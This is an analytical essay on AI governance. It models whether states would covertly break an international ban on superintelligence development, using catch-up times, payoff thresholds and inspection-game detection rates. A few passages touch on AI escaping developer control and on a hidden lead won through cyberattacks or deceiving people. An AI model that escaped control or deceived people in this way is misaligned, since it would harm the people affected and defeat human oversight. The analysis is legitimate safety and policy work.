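The technical governance team at MIRI writes that a country outside its proposed agreement might build superintelligence itself, or might host forbidden research for a member in a place that inspectors do not visit. Few people can advance frontier AI, and MIRI expects that even a handful of researchers moving to such a country would make a disproportionate difference there.

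Members also have to pay to watch the countries outside the ban, which gives other countries a reason not to join. Each member's share of the cost falls quickly as the ban spreads. Suppose there are 100 states, each outsider costs the same to watch, and members split the cost equally. If 20 members watch 80 outsiders, each member pays for four. When membership grows to 80, that share falls to a quarter of one outsider, a sixteenth as much. The saving is larger than in the lighthouse example because there are fewer outsiders to watch as well as more members to share the cost. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate most over these costs and suggests that the United States and China pay much of them at the start.

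Its proposal would reward countries that join and penalize those that refuse. Members would have access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent development in countries that have not joined.

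MIRI argues that a ban could work without every country, mainly because of how few companies make the necessary chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the processors, and three firms dominate the specialised memory they need. If the United States, China and their allies joined, MIRI thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce the most advanced AI hardware, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

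Research is harder to contain, because a country with few chips can still work on methods that need fewer of them. MIRI accepts that this could eventually cancel the members' hardware advantage, though it thinks a country short of computing power would need many years. It proposes that members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, staff or supply prohibited research anywhere in the world. This rule would give a government grounds to punish researchers who go abroad on their own initiative, but it would do less to stop a government from sending them, since that same government would be responsible for enforcing it.

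Whether a new member makes cheating more or less tempting therefore depends on what it could have done outside the ban. A country with no chips or AI researchers was never a rival, so its joining adds nothing to a defector's prize, but it removes a possible site for a hidden laboratory. When a country with a leading AI programme joins, a defector has one less rival and a larger prize, but the ban can hardly work without that country. If the major powers join first, as MIRI recommends, their joining creates most of the prize for a lone defector while many countries that could host a hidden laboratory are still outside. As those countries join, they make the prize harder to win without enlarging it.

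## How large a lead could a lone hidden programme build?

In the ten-state examples, a lone defector took the whole prize as soon as its programme finished. The examples don't cover how long finishing would take, or whether the other states could still stop the defector or catch up. When other states comply, the legal frontier stops moving, so it is easier to pass. But the defector also has fewer new results to copy, may struggle to buy chips, and has to hide its work.

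### Passing a frontier that has stopped

Gan calculates how quickly a country that is behind could catch up by cheating on a pause. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause, but the follower secretly cheats. If it starts on the first day, it draws level with the leader's frozen AI after 12 months. If it complies for a year first, it catches up 8.61 months after it starts cheating, and if it complies for two years, it takes only 5.74 months.

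The follower starts equally far behind in all three cases. It catches up faster later on because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. He also assumes diminishing returns, so four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. The follower's capacity for research therefore doubles every year, even in years when it does no forbidden research.

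The first figure, 12 months, is a model input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The group judged that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly a year to catch a leader that halted. Gan calculated the two shorter times from his equations. He also assumes that the secret programme runs as fast as an open one would, so his figures leave out any time lost to hiding it.

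### Learning from the leader

Most of the follower's early progress comes from what Gan calls diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading country. He measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. On this scale,

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% × (leader's level − follower's level).

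Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Its contribution shrinks as the gap closes and reaches zero when the two countries are level, leaving the follower with only its own research. At that point the follower is advancing at about 42% of its initial speed, even though its research capacity has doubled.

This is why a country six months behind needs a year to catch up. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt and its own research speed stays constant, then

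catch-up time = lead in months × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is progress from diffusion divided by progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower copies almost nothing, u is close to zero and it catches up in about the length of the lead. If it gets four fifths of its progress from copying, u is 4 and it takes about twice as long.

A leader that complies with the ban becomes easier to pass, but it also slows down a defector that was copying it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares China to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP, a think tank, estimates that American companies' advantage in computing power alone would give them a lead of about 13 months,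 and that Chinese companies win back about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. These estimates are indirect and concern companies working in the open, but they support Gan's assumption that a follower gets much of its progress from the leader.

A country that does more of its own research is a more dangerous defector. Gan keeps the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed the same, but reduces the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The follower catches up in 7.6 months if that share is 41% instead of 81%, and in 6.0 months with no diffusion. If it also has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

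Theft could shorten these times further. A government that stole the leader's frozen model would catch up at once and could begin its secret programme from that level.

### When the two countries start level

If two countries at the same level agree to pause, the one that cheats is ahead from the first day. It has no gap to close, so Gan calculates how long a secret programme would take to cover a given distance. The longest distance he considers is his whole scale, which takes 18 months at full speed. A programme that starts a year into the pause would cover it in 11.24 months, because the country would have more chips by then. One that starts after two years would need 6.52 months.

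Full speed means putting half of the country's AI computing power into research on more capable models, which would be very hard to hide. With the same diminishing returns, a programme with 10% of that amount runs at about 32% of full speed, and one with 1% runs at 10%. Gan's equations give the following times, in months, to cover the whole scale.

| Computing power, compared with full speed | Programme starts with the pause | Starts after one year | Starts after two years | Country adds no chips during the pause |
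|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 11 | 6.5 | 32 |
| 10% | 33 | 24 | 15 | 100 |
| 1% | 51 | 40 | 30 | 317 |

In the first three columns of times, the hidden programme keeps the same share of a growing stock of chips. A programme with 1% of the computing power would finish in about four years if it started when the pause began, but would need 26 years if the country could add no chips. How much a defector gains from years of apparent compliance therefore depends largely on whether the ban lets computing power grow.

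### Getting and hiding the chips

Present training runs give some idea of how much a government would have to hide. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. He added that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI does. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout, they note, the evader would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else, such as lucrative inference. It would presumably also give up much of the income that inference would have earned.

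The hardwired pause would make this harder over time. It would end the production of training-capable chips, and governments would phase out the old ones once enough inference-only chips were available. The country's total computing power could keep growing, but its capacity to train a new frontier model would shrink. A government that waited two years before cheating would then have fewer chips capable of training than when it signed.

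The table uses Gan's equations to show how this affects the time a follower that starts six months behind needs to catch up, if it begins cheating on the first day of the pause.

| | Its computing power keeps doubling | Its computing power stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **It can still learn from the leader** | 12 months | 15 months |
| **It has only its own research** | 20 months | 39 months |

With fixed computing power, the follower also gains nothing by waiting, since it needs 15 months whenever it starts. If the stock of chips shrinks, waiting makes the follower slower. If the chips available to a hidden programme halved every two years, a programme that started with 10% of full-speed computing power would never finish, because it would lose chips faster than its improving AI could make up for the loss. It would stall a little over two fifths of the way along Gan's scale.

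If a follower relies heavily on copying, better security may delay it more than a slower supply of chips would. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. Slower diffusion would not delay an equal rival that copies nothing.

The hardwired pause has weaknesses not reflected in these figures. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that a pause may fail if governments do not count existing training-capable chips thoroughly enough. They also say that hiding a defection could become easier as training methods grow more efficient. A secret group could use existing AI to search for such methods, and inference-only chips would run that AI very well. A tenfold gain in efficiency would help a hidden programme as much as having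 ten times the chips.

Phasing out chips would also slow the response. In Gan's main example, compliant countries can restart with the computing power they have added during the pause. Under a hardwired pause, they might have to rebuild training-capable chips before they could train anything new. A defector with a large hidden stock would then have an advantage over countries that had given theirs up, even if its own programme was slow.

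### The level at which development stops

A secret programme's speed also depends on how capable the legally available AI is. The LessWrong essay *AI breakout time* argues that a rogue developer needs less time to make a given amount of progress when a pause sets a higher limit, because existing models help to build their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities would therefore be quicker than going from 60% to 80%.

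Gan builds the same effect into his model. With equal computing power, research is ten times as fast at the top of his scale as at the bottom. A full-speed programme takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and only 3 to cover the second.

This matters for Plan A, which would pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, close to the top of Gan's scale. If computing power doubled every six months until the planned restart in 2040, it would grow about a thousandfold. A country that hid a thousandth of its computing power in 2040 would have as much in secret as it had in total in 2035. Since research capacity grows more slowly than computing power, a programme that kept the same share of the country's chips would run about 32 times as fast at the end of the pause as at the start, even without improvements to its own AI.

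Computing power might grow much more slowly than this. Inspectors would be counting each country's chips anyway, so an agreement could limit the total as well as check its use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an earlier paper by Gan, reports a warning from the AI Futures Project (2026) that, without such a limit, computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends. A defector could use the same chips before then if it could get them away from the inspectors.

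### When would a lead be decisive?

Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen AI, but he points out that this may be wrong. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower is ahead after a year, but when the leader restarts, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6.

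The leader recovers quickly because it was always much better at research. At the same level of AI and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Under Gan's equations, when the leader restarts, the follower has been ahead for two years and is about a fifth of the way along the scale. The leader overtakes it less than two months later. If the leader never restarted, the follower would finish in month 48, so the leader could wait until nearly month 46 to restart and still finish first.

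The leader therefore has either 12 months or nearly 46 to respond, depending on what the follower can do with a temporary lead. If slightly better AI would let the follower disable the leader's programme, passing the leader might be enough. If the follower needed AI at the top of the scale, it would probably lose the race, despite having secretly run it alone for three years.

Equal countries have less room for delay. If one cheats at full speed from the start of the pause, it finishes at month 18. If the other discovers this after a year and restarts at once, it finishes at about month 23. The 12-month head start shrinks to five months because the second country restarts with more chips than the defector had at the start. These figures assume that neither learns from the other. Once the second country knows about the programme, its spies might be able to shorten the gap.

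The weakest states had the most to gain from defecting in the ten-state example, but they would also take the longest to build a lead and be the easiest to overtake. A state as strong as the leader, which already has plenty of chips and researchers, is much better placed to win by starting in secret.

Even finishing first may not bring the control that the payoff T assumes. Such control is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as one sufficient for complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of a race to AGI would completely dominate the losers. Without such an advantage, they write, the winner could not dominate the losers, at least if the losers acted together, and the losers might eventually catch up. They make this argument against racing, but it applies equally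 to cheating on a ban. A defector that finished first and gained only a few years of faster growth would get much less than full control.

Some of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of retaliation that stops one nuclear power from dictating to another. The paper also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Other sceptics think espionage would soon erase any lead.

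The value of a lead also depends on how much AI speeds up other technology. Rendall and his co-authors quote a forecast that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. At that rate, a five-month lead would be worth a little over four years of ordinary progress. That might be enough to transform a country's weapons, but sceptics reply that even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production. A missile defence designed by an AI would still take factories, test sites and a great deal of time to build.

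If a secret programme's lead became decisive only after a large military build-up, the build-up would give others another chance to discover the programme and respond. A lead that worked through cyberattacks, or through persuading or deceiving people, would need much less equipment and could stay hidden longer. The case for a decisive hidden lead is therefore strongest if software alone can do most of the damage.

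A rival that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent may also attack before that happens. Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears, even if unjustified, could make states quick to act in a crisis. A secret programme could therefore provoke a war without coming close to a decisive lead.

### Time to be careful

A lone defector does have one advantage over a country in a race, since it can spend more of its lead on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing means giving up some safety for speed, citing, among other work, *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors. A developer can delay its AI to make it safer and still finish first, but only while its lead lasts.

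Suppose an AI would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe if its developer took no extra precautions, and each month of precautions cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. A developer one month ahead of its nearest rival can reduce the risk to 36% before the rival catches up, and one six months ahead can reduce it to 21%. If a developer has no rivals and is willing to spend two years on precautions, the risk falls to about 3%.

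Gan's model gives a much larger example of the same effect. At full speed, a leader considered on its own has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it has no foreign rival and its companies coordinate, they choose to put only 0.06% of their computing power into making AI more capable. By his equations, development would then take nearly six years instead of 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. A racing follower would overtake a leader that slow in about 14 months. The leader has to put in at least 0.85% to stay ahead. With a rival, the safest constant share is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance that one country or the other causes a catastrophe.

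The defector may also benefit from safety research that others do during the ban. In Gan's model, countries continue this research while they pause, and a year of it reduces the danger of every later AI by nearly two thirds. Much of the research would probably be public, because members would want one another's AI to be safe. A country that secretly restarted development a few years into a ban could then build a safer AI than it could have at the beginning.

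A covert developer is still in a hurry, though, because the longer it takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If inspectors have a 3% chance of finding the programme each month, an 18-month programme has a 42% chance of being discovered before it finishes, and a six-year programme has an 89% chance. Secrecy also makes it harder to ask outside experts to test the AI, and pausing after a bad result adds months in which the programme might be discovered. A defector with no rivals can therefore take as much care as it likes only if it is confident that nobody will find it.

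## Would the danger of the AI deter the defector?

A defector benefits only if it survives the AI it builds. In Gan's game, a lone programme has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and cheating is still worthwhile at that risk, but many people who want a ban think the danger is much greater. If nobody can control superintelligence, a state that builds it in secret gains nothing, no matter how well other states comply.

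The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, on its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that no government that understood the threat would want to rush ahead, because nobody is close to making a superintelligence serve its operators and leaders do not want to die. If catastrophe were certain, the lone defector's payoff in Gan's formulas would fall from 3.2 to −0.8, leaving only the cost of the programme. According to the supplement, people who expect a defection are picturing a government that sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The supplement accepts that a reckless state with that belief might try, so it still calls for monitoring and enforcement, by military force if necessary.

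The supplement compares such a defector with North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because nobody would win a nuclear war. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since fear stopped North Korea from using the weapons but not from building them. Fear would protect a ban on AI in the same way only if leaders feared building superintelligence as they now fear launching nuclear missiles.

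*The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, 2026) argues that a pause serves governments' own interests if they think losing control of an AI is bad enough and likely enough to make the expected value of racing negative. A warhead mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner only through retaliation, but an AI that escapes control also threatens its developer. The essay argues that the perceived harm has been rising since 2023, but it doesn't claim that governments are frightened enough yet. It cites current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain from racing.

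### The case for a trust dilemma

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same assumptions make a race so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other does.

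To illustrate this, they give a state a payoff of 10 if both comply (C), 2 if it alone defects (T), 1 if both race (R) and 0 if it alone complies (S). (Their table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) A state gains 1 by defecting if its rival defects but loses 8 if its rival complies, so the rival's compliance removes the temptation to defect.

With these numbers, a state needs very little trust to comply. If it thinks the other state will comply with probability q, complying is worth 10q and defecting is worth 2q + (1 − q). Complying is therefore better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement might hardly be necessary. They also say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The game would still be a trust dilemma in that case, but the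 trust required rises quickly as the preference weakens. If T were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be 50% confident that the other would comply, and if T were 9.9, it would need to be 91% confident.

The value of T is therefore crucial, and Katzke and Futerman partly settle it by assumption. They assume that states want security rather than dominance, so states may still defect out of fear, but mostly not out of greed. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that China is 20% likely to build it if America does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections convinced this government that the chance of a Chinese programme was below 10%, it would stop, but a government that also wanted the power superintelligence might bring could carry on.

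Some of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe would deter a secret programme less than others. They expect rivals to threaten or attack a country close to superintelligence, but rivals can do so only if they find out. Katzke and Futerman think they would, because such a project would be very hard to hide. They also warn that whoever controlled the AI could overthrow democratic government at home. Citizens have good reason to fear that, but a ruler who expects to control the AI may see it as one of the benefits.

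Loss of control would threaten even a programme that nobody discovers. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overwhelm every other military would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If so, the greater the lead a secret programme could win, the more dangerous it is likely to be. This is a good reason to expect more risk than slower progress would bring, but they do not estimate how likely loss of control is, and their argument does not show that the risk is high enough to make cheating a bad choice.

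### How dangerous must a lone programme be?

Gan's payoff formulas make it possible to calculate that level. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probability of catastrophe when no country, one country or both countries advance. Y is the value of survival, Z the value of full control, c the cost of developing the AI and d the cost of pausing. If the countries share control equally, both under the ban and in a race, each has V = Y + Z/2 at stake. The net incentives to defect are then

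T − C = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − (1 − p₀)V − (c − d)

R − S = (1 − p₂)V − (1 − p₁)Y − (c − d).

The first applies if the other country complies and the second if it races. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the costs. The two terms containing p₁ add up to (1 − p₁)(2Y + Z), which is 2(1 − p₁)V, so

(T − C) − (R − S) = V × (p₀ + p₂ − 2p₁).

The other country's compliance raises the net incentive to defect only if the second programme adds more risk than the first, that is, if p₀ + p₂ > 2p₁. Gan does not state this result, but it follows from his formulas.

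The next table keeps his other values, including p₀ = 10% and p₂ = 40%, and changes only the risk from a lone programme.

| Risk from a lone programme (p₁) | Net incentive if the other complies | Net incentive if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 20% (Gan's value) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 34% | 0 | 0.54 |
| 40% | −0.30 | 0.60 |

Above 25%, the other country's compliance lowers the net incentive to defect. Between 25% and 34%, a government still gains by cheating on a compliant rival, but less than it would gain by joining a race. Above 34%, it no longer gains by cheating on a compliant rival, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. The last column rises because a country that waits while its rival builds alone is also exposed to p₁.

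In this game, a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is enough to deter a lone defector, so the objection holds even if catastrophe is far from certain. But the threshold depends on how much the defector already has and how much it values survival. The following table shows the risk above which defecting alone is no longer worthwhile, with p₀ still at 10%.

| | Two equal countries | Ten equal states |
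|---|---|---|
| Survival worth 1, full control worth 4 | 34% | 63% |
| Survival worth 10, full control worth 4 | 19% | 29% |

With Gan's values, a state with a tenth of the control would accept nearly twice as much risk as a state with half. If states value survival more highly, the difference shrinks but does not disappear. The danger is therefore least likely to deter the small and dissatisfied states that gain most from defecting.

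The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a much lower threshold by treating catastrophe as worse. Each side gets zero if nobody builds the AI. If one side builds it, that side gains W from a success and loses D in a catastrophe. Building alone is then worse than not building when the risk of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W. In Gan's two-country game, victory adds 2 to the 3 that a country has under the ban, and a catastrophe takes away the 3, so D is only one and a half times W. That ratio gives a threshold of 40%, which the other risks and losses in his model reduce to 34%.

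Two leaders who agree about the risk could therefore disagree about whether to cheat. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. That would deter a government that thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but not one with Gan's values. A leader's ratio may also differ from the state's. A commenter on the post says a powerful person might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

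### Fear of a race can protect a cheat

Evidence that an AI race would be disastrous does not show that a lone programme would be too. Suppose p₂ is 60% instead of 40%, while p₁ stays at 20%. A government still gains 0.7 by defecting if the other complies, because that gain does not depend on p₂. But it now loses 0.2 by joining a race, so a compliant country that discovered the cheating would rather let it continue than restart its own programme.

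With Gan's other values, this happens whenever p₂ is above about 53%. The countries are then in a game of chicken, and the same fear that should keep them in the ban discourages them from responding to a violation. Gan finds the same problem when he uses risks from his simulation of AI progress instead of the ones he chose for the game. Full compliance with a 36-month pause then carries a 2.3% risk, and a race from the start carries an 80% risk. The leader would not restart development in response to a secret programme, so no amount of monitoring deters one. But after about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the threat to restart is believable.

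In that game, other governments can respond only by restarting their own AI development. Governments too frightened to race might instead impose sanctions, or sabotage or attack the defector's programme. They would still have to find the programme in time, and an attack could start a war.

In some models the second programme adds hardly any danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind *The Selfish Moratorium*, assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In its model, a winner that paused is perfectly safe, and one that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, based on surveys of experts. The LessWrong post makes a similar assumption about the winner.

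Their model gives two thresholds. Let L be how bad losing control is, with a safe victory worth 1. W now stands for the share of the prize that a safe loser misses, s for a racing winner's chance of staying safe, σ for uncertainty about the technology, and q for the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

L ≥ Wq(1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) / (1 − s) − 1,

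and pauses even though its rival races if

L ≥ sWq(e^((1−s)/σ) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, two equal states have thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9. Between these values, each state would pause if the other did, but not alone. A lone racer wins 82% of the time, so it brings a 12% risk of catastrophe. If the second state races too, the risk rises only to 15%. Because the first programme adds far more danger than the second, a rival's restraint weakens the incentive to race, as the condition derived from Gan's formulas predicts.

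The result changes if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. Once L reached about 1, the leader would pause whatever the follower did, but the follower would keep racing against a paused leader until L reached 3.7. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", and it closely resembles a ban with a covert defector. In their model, however, somebody still wins when both sides pause, so it describes a slower and safer race better than a ban that stops development for good.

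### The least worried government

States might not all understand the danger in the same way, which weakens the original objection that they would comply if they understood it. Roussel and colleagues assign both states the same cost of losing control and leave differing beliefs to future work. Abraham and colleagues also assume, in their RAND model of the race, that both countries perceive the same risks. A ban can fail because one government is less worried than the rest, even if most are frightened enough to comply.

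An honest mistake about the danger could be enough to make a government cheat. Suppose a lone programme really has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, well above the 63% that deters each of ten equal states. Their governments estimate the risk independently, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each government has about a 4% chance of putting the risk below 63%, but there is about a 35% chance that at least one of the ten does, and the one that underestimated the danger most would be the one that cheats.

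In practice, governments' estimates of the danger would be correlated, since they read much of the same research. That makes a lone optimist less likely, although a shared mistake could tempt several governments at once. A government could also learn from the others' restraint. If nine states with capable scientists thought an AI was too dangerous to build, the tenth should consider whether it had overlooked a risk. But it might suspect that the others were exaggerating the danger to hold it back. It might also have made a real technical discovery that it could not reveal without admitting to forbidden research.

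According to the supplement, countries that fear AI can change the incentives of one that doesn't. If the leaders of the major powers made it clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed about the danger would probably not want to test their resolve. But that leader would have to expect to be caught, so the warning would do less to deter a state that thought it could keep its programme secret.

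Even agreement that the AI is very dangerous would not guarantee a ban. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think accelerating would hurt them more than being first would help them, but that they may still race because each expects the other to. To avoid a race, they would need to believe that the others will hold back, as well as that the AI is dangerous.

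### Safety research can weaken the deterrent

A lone developer can be more careful than one in a race, so a government might accept that racing is suicidal and still think it could build the AI safely by itself. In Gan's game, cutting p₁ from 20% to 12% through extra care would raise the net incentive to cheat on a complying rival from 0.7 to 1.1. But according to the supplement, nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so extra time would help only if the developer could use it to solve that problem.

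A ban is supposed to give researchers that time. Suppose that when the ban began, a lone programme would have a 50% risk of catastrophe, above the two-country threshold of 34%. If safety research reduced the danger as quickly as in Gan's simulation, that risk would fall to 34% in about six months and to 22% after a year. The research would make everyone safer if development resumed, but it would also make cheating attractive to a government that fear had deterred at the start. Members could end the ban once they agreed that development was safe enough, but one government might reach that conclusion before the others.

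### Fear also affects where governments set the limit

In the two-by-two games, each state chooses between stopping and building something that may be fatal. A real treaty would set a cap on capability, and a defector could go slightly over it. If governments were more frightened of AI, they would probably agree on a lower cap. A defector would then have more room to exceed the cap without much risk, so fear might change the level at which a country cheats without removing its reason to cheat.

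A small example shows that defection can pay off despite the danger. Suppose each of two countries gains 1 for every step of capability that both are allowed, and a defector gains 1.6 for every step it takes beyond the cap. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1% times the square of the highest level reached, and each country loses 100 if a catastrophe happens. The best common cap is level 5, with a 2.5% risk. A lone defector does best by continuing to level 8, which raises the risk to 6.4% but leaves it 0.9 better off on average, even after counting the added risk.

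If the AI were twice as dangerous at every level, the best common cap would fall to 2.5, but a defector would still gain 0.45 by going to level 4, even though this would raise the risk from 1.25% to 3.2%. Doubling the danger halves the cap, the size of the breach and the gain from it. If hiding the programme reduced the defector's payoff by 0.5, cheating would leave it better off in the first case but not in the second. Greater danger therefore helps deter cheating by reducing the gain, although the added risk from a small breach is never enough to deter it alone.

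The example assumes that a little extra capability brings a little extra power. If a decisive lead required AI near the level that everyone fears, a small breach of a low cap would not provide it, and a defector that kept going would face the danger it had hoped to avoid. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that a somewhat larger training run would break the agreement without coming close to superintelligence. Plan A would stop at the level of top human experts, where a little more capability might bring much more power and danger. The lower-cap argument therefore better explains why states might cheat for a limited advantage than why they would secretly try to take control of the world.

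Sytsma and Moon (2026), in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, find that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating but not all of it. In their game-theoretic model, a government is less inclined to cheat if it would also suffer from any catastrophe its cheating might cause. But they find that deterring a "purely positional" defection, one that aims to reach AGI first, requires detection. The same would apply to a small breach of a low cap that improved a state's position while adding little danger, and to a programme whose leaders were confident, rightly or wrongly, that they could control what they built.

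## How much detection would make defection unprofitable, and for how long?

A covert defector gets T if it escapes discovery, and R if the other country finds its programme in time and restarts its own. If the chance of a timely discovery is q, secret defection is worth qR + (1 − q)T on average, and complying is worth C. Complying is therefore at least as good when

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With Gan's payoffs, defection becomes unprofitable when the chance of detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The threshold is that low because a defector gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if the other country catches it.

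At this threshold, a government that tries anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. That wouldn't matter if every government had these payoffs and calculated correctly. But one that wanted control more than Gan assumes, or thought it was better than others at hiding things, might still try, and would probably succeed.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians call problems of this kind inspection games. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another player, who may gain by breaking a rule, is obeying it. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at RAND, studies an early example. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of such work and now also covers auditing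 and pollution control.

In early 1963, the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. If there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have a 15% chance of reaching a given secret test, and seven would have a 35% chance. As an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks points out, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

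Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how much detection an arms control treaty needs. A state gains something from a violation that goes unnoticed and pays a penalty for one that the inspector detects. It obeys the treaty if

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty).

This is the same threshold as before. In Gan's example, the gain is T − C, or 0.7, and the penalty is C − R, or 1.5. If the penalty stayed the same, doubling the gain would raise the threshold from 32% to 48%, and a gain ten times as large would raise it to 82%.

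Avenhaus also applies inspection games to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If the fare is 3 and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in 20 is enough to make buying a ticket worthwhile. A transport company that can't afford more inspectors can raise the fine instead. Parties to an AI ban can't raise the penalty as easily, because their main penalty is a return to racing, which would hurt them too.

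False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to make defection unprofitable. Suppose an honest country has a 10% chance of facing a false accusation, and the accusation starts a race just as a true one would. Complying is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the required chance of detection rises from 32% to 39%.

If a state always complied, inspections would produce nothing but false alarms. The inspector would then have reason to stop inspecting, which would give the state reason to cheat. Avenhaus finds that steady compliance is not an equilibrium when the inspector is free to decide each time whether to inspect. It becomes one if the inspector announces a policy in advance and commits to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. An AI ban might need such a commitment most after ten years in which inspectors had found no violations, when finance ministries might question the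 cost of inspections.

### More states to watch, and more states watching

In the ten-state example, the threshold is much higher than 32%, because a lone defector gains 2.14 instead of 0.7 and has less to lose if the others find out. In that case, two or three of them would restart, leaving the defector with 0.6 or 0.4, compared with 1.06 for complying. The others would need an 82% chance of catching the defector in time if two would restart, or 76% if three would.

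But wide compliance also means that more governments are looking for covert programmes. If each of nine governments independently has a 5% chance of finding a programme in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

Nine states would have a combined 76% chance of finding the programme if each had a 15% chance, and a combined 82% chance if each had about 18%. In the two-country game, the only watcher needs a 32% chance. If the watchers really are independent, wide compliance more than doubles the overall chance of detection that a ban needs, but roughly halves the chance each member has to achieve.

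But independence is doubtful, because governments would look for much the same things. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises plans that rely on watching computing power, chips and data centres, because better algorithms can bring progress that these signs do not reveal. Its example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies did on their frontier models. R1 surprised senior American policymakers and many leading developers at the same time. A secret programme that needed few chips could escape all nine watchers for the same reason.

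Suppose that only one secret programme in five leaves signs that outsiders can see, and that each watcher has a 25% chance of spotting such a programme and no chance of spotting the others. Each watcher still finds 5% of all programmes, as before, but the nine together now find only about 18%, and adding more watchers could never bring the total above 20%. A different kind of evidence, perhaps from employees who report violations, would help more than another government looking at the same satellite pictures.

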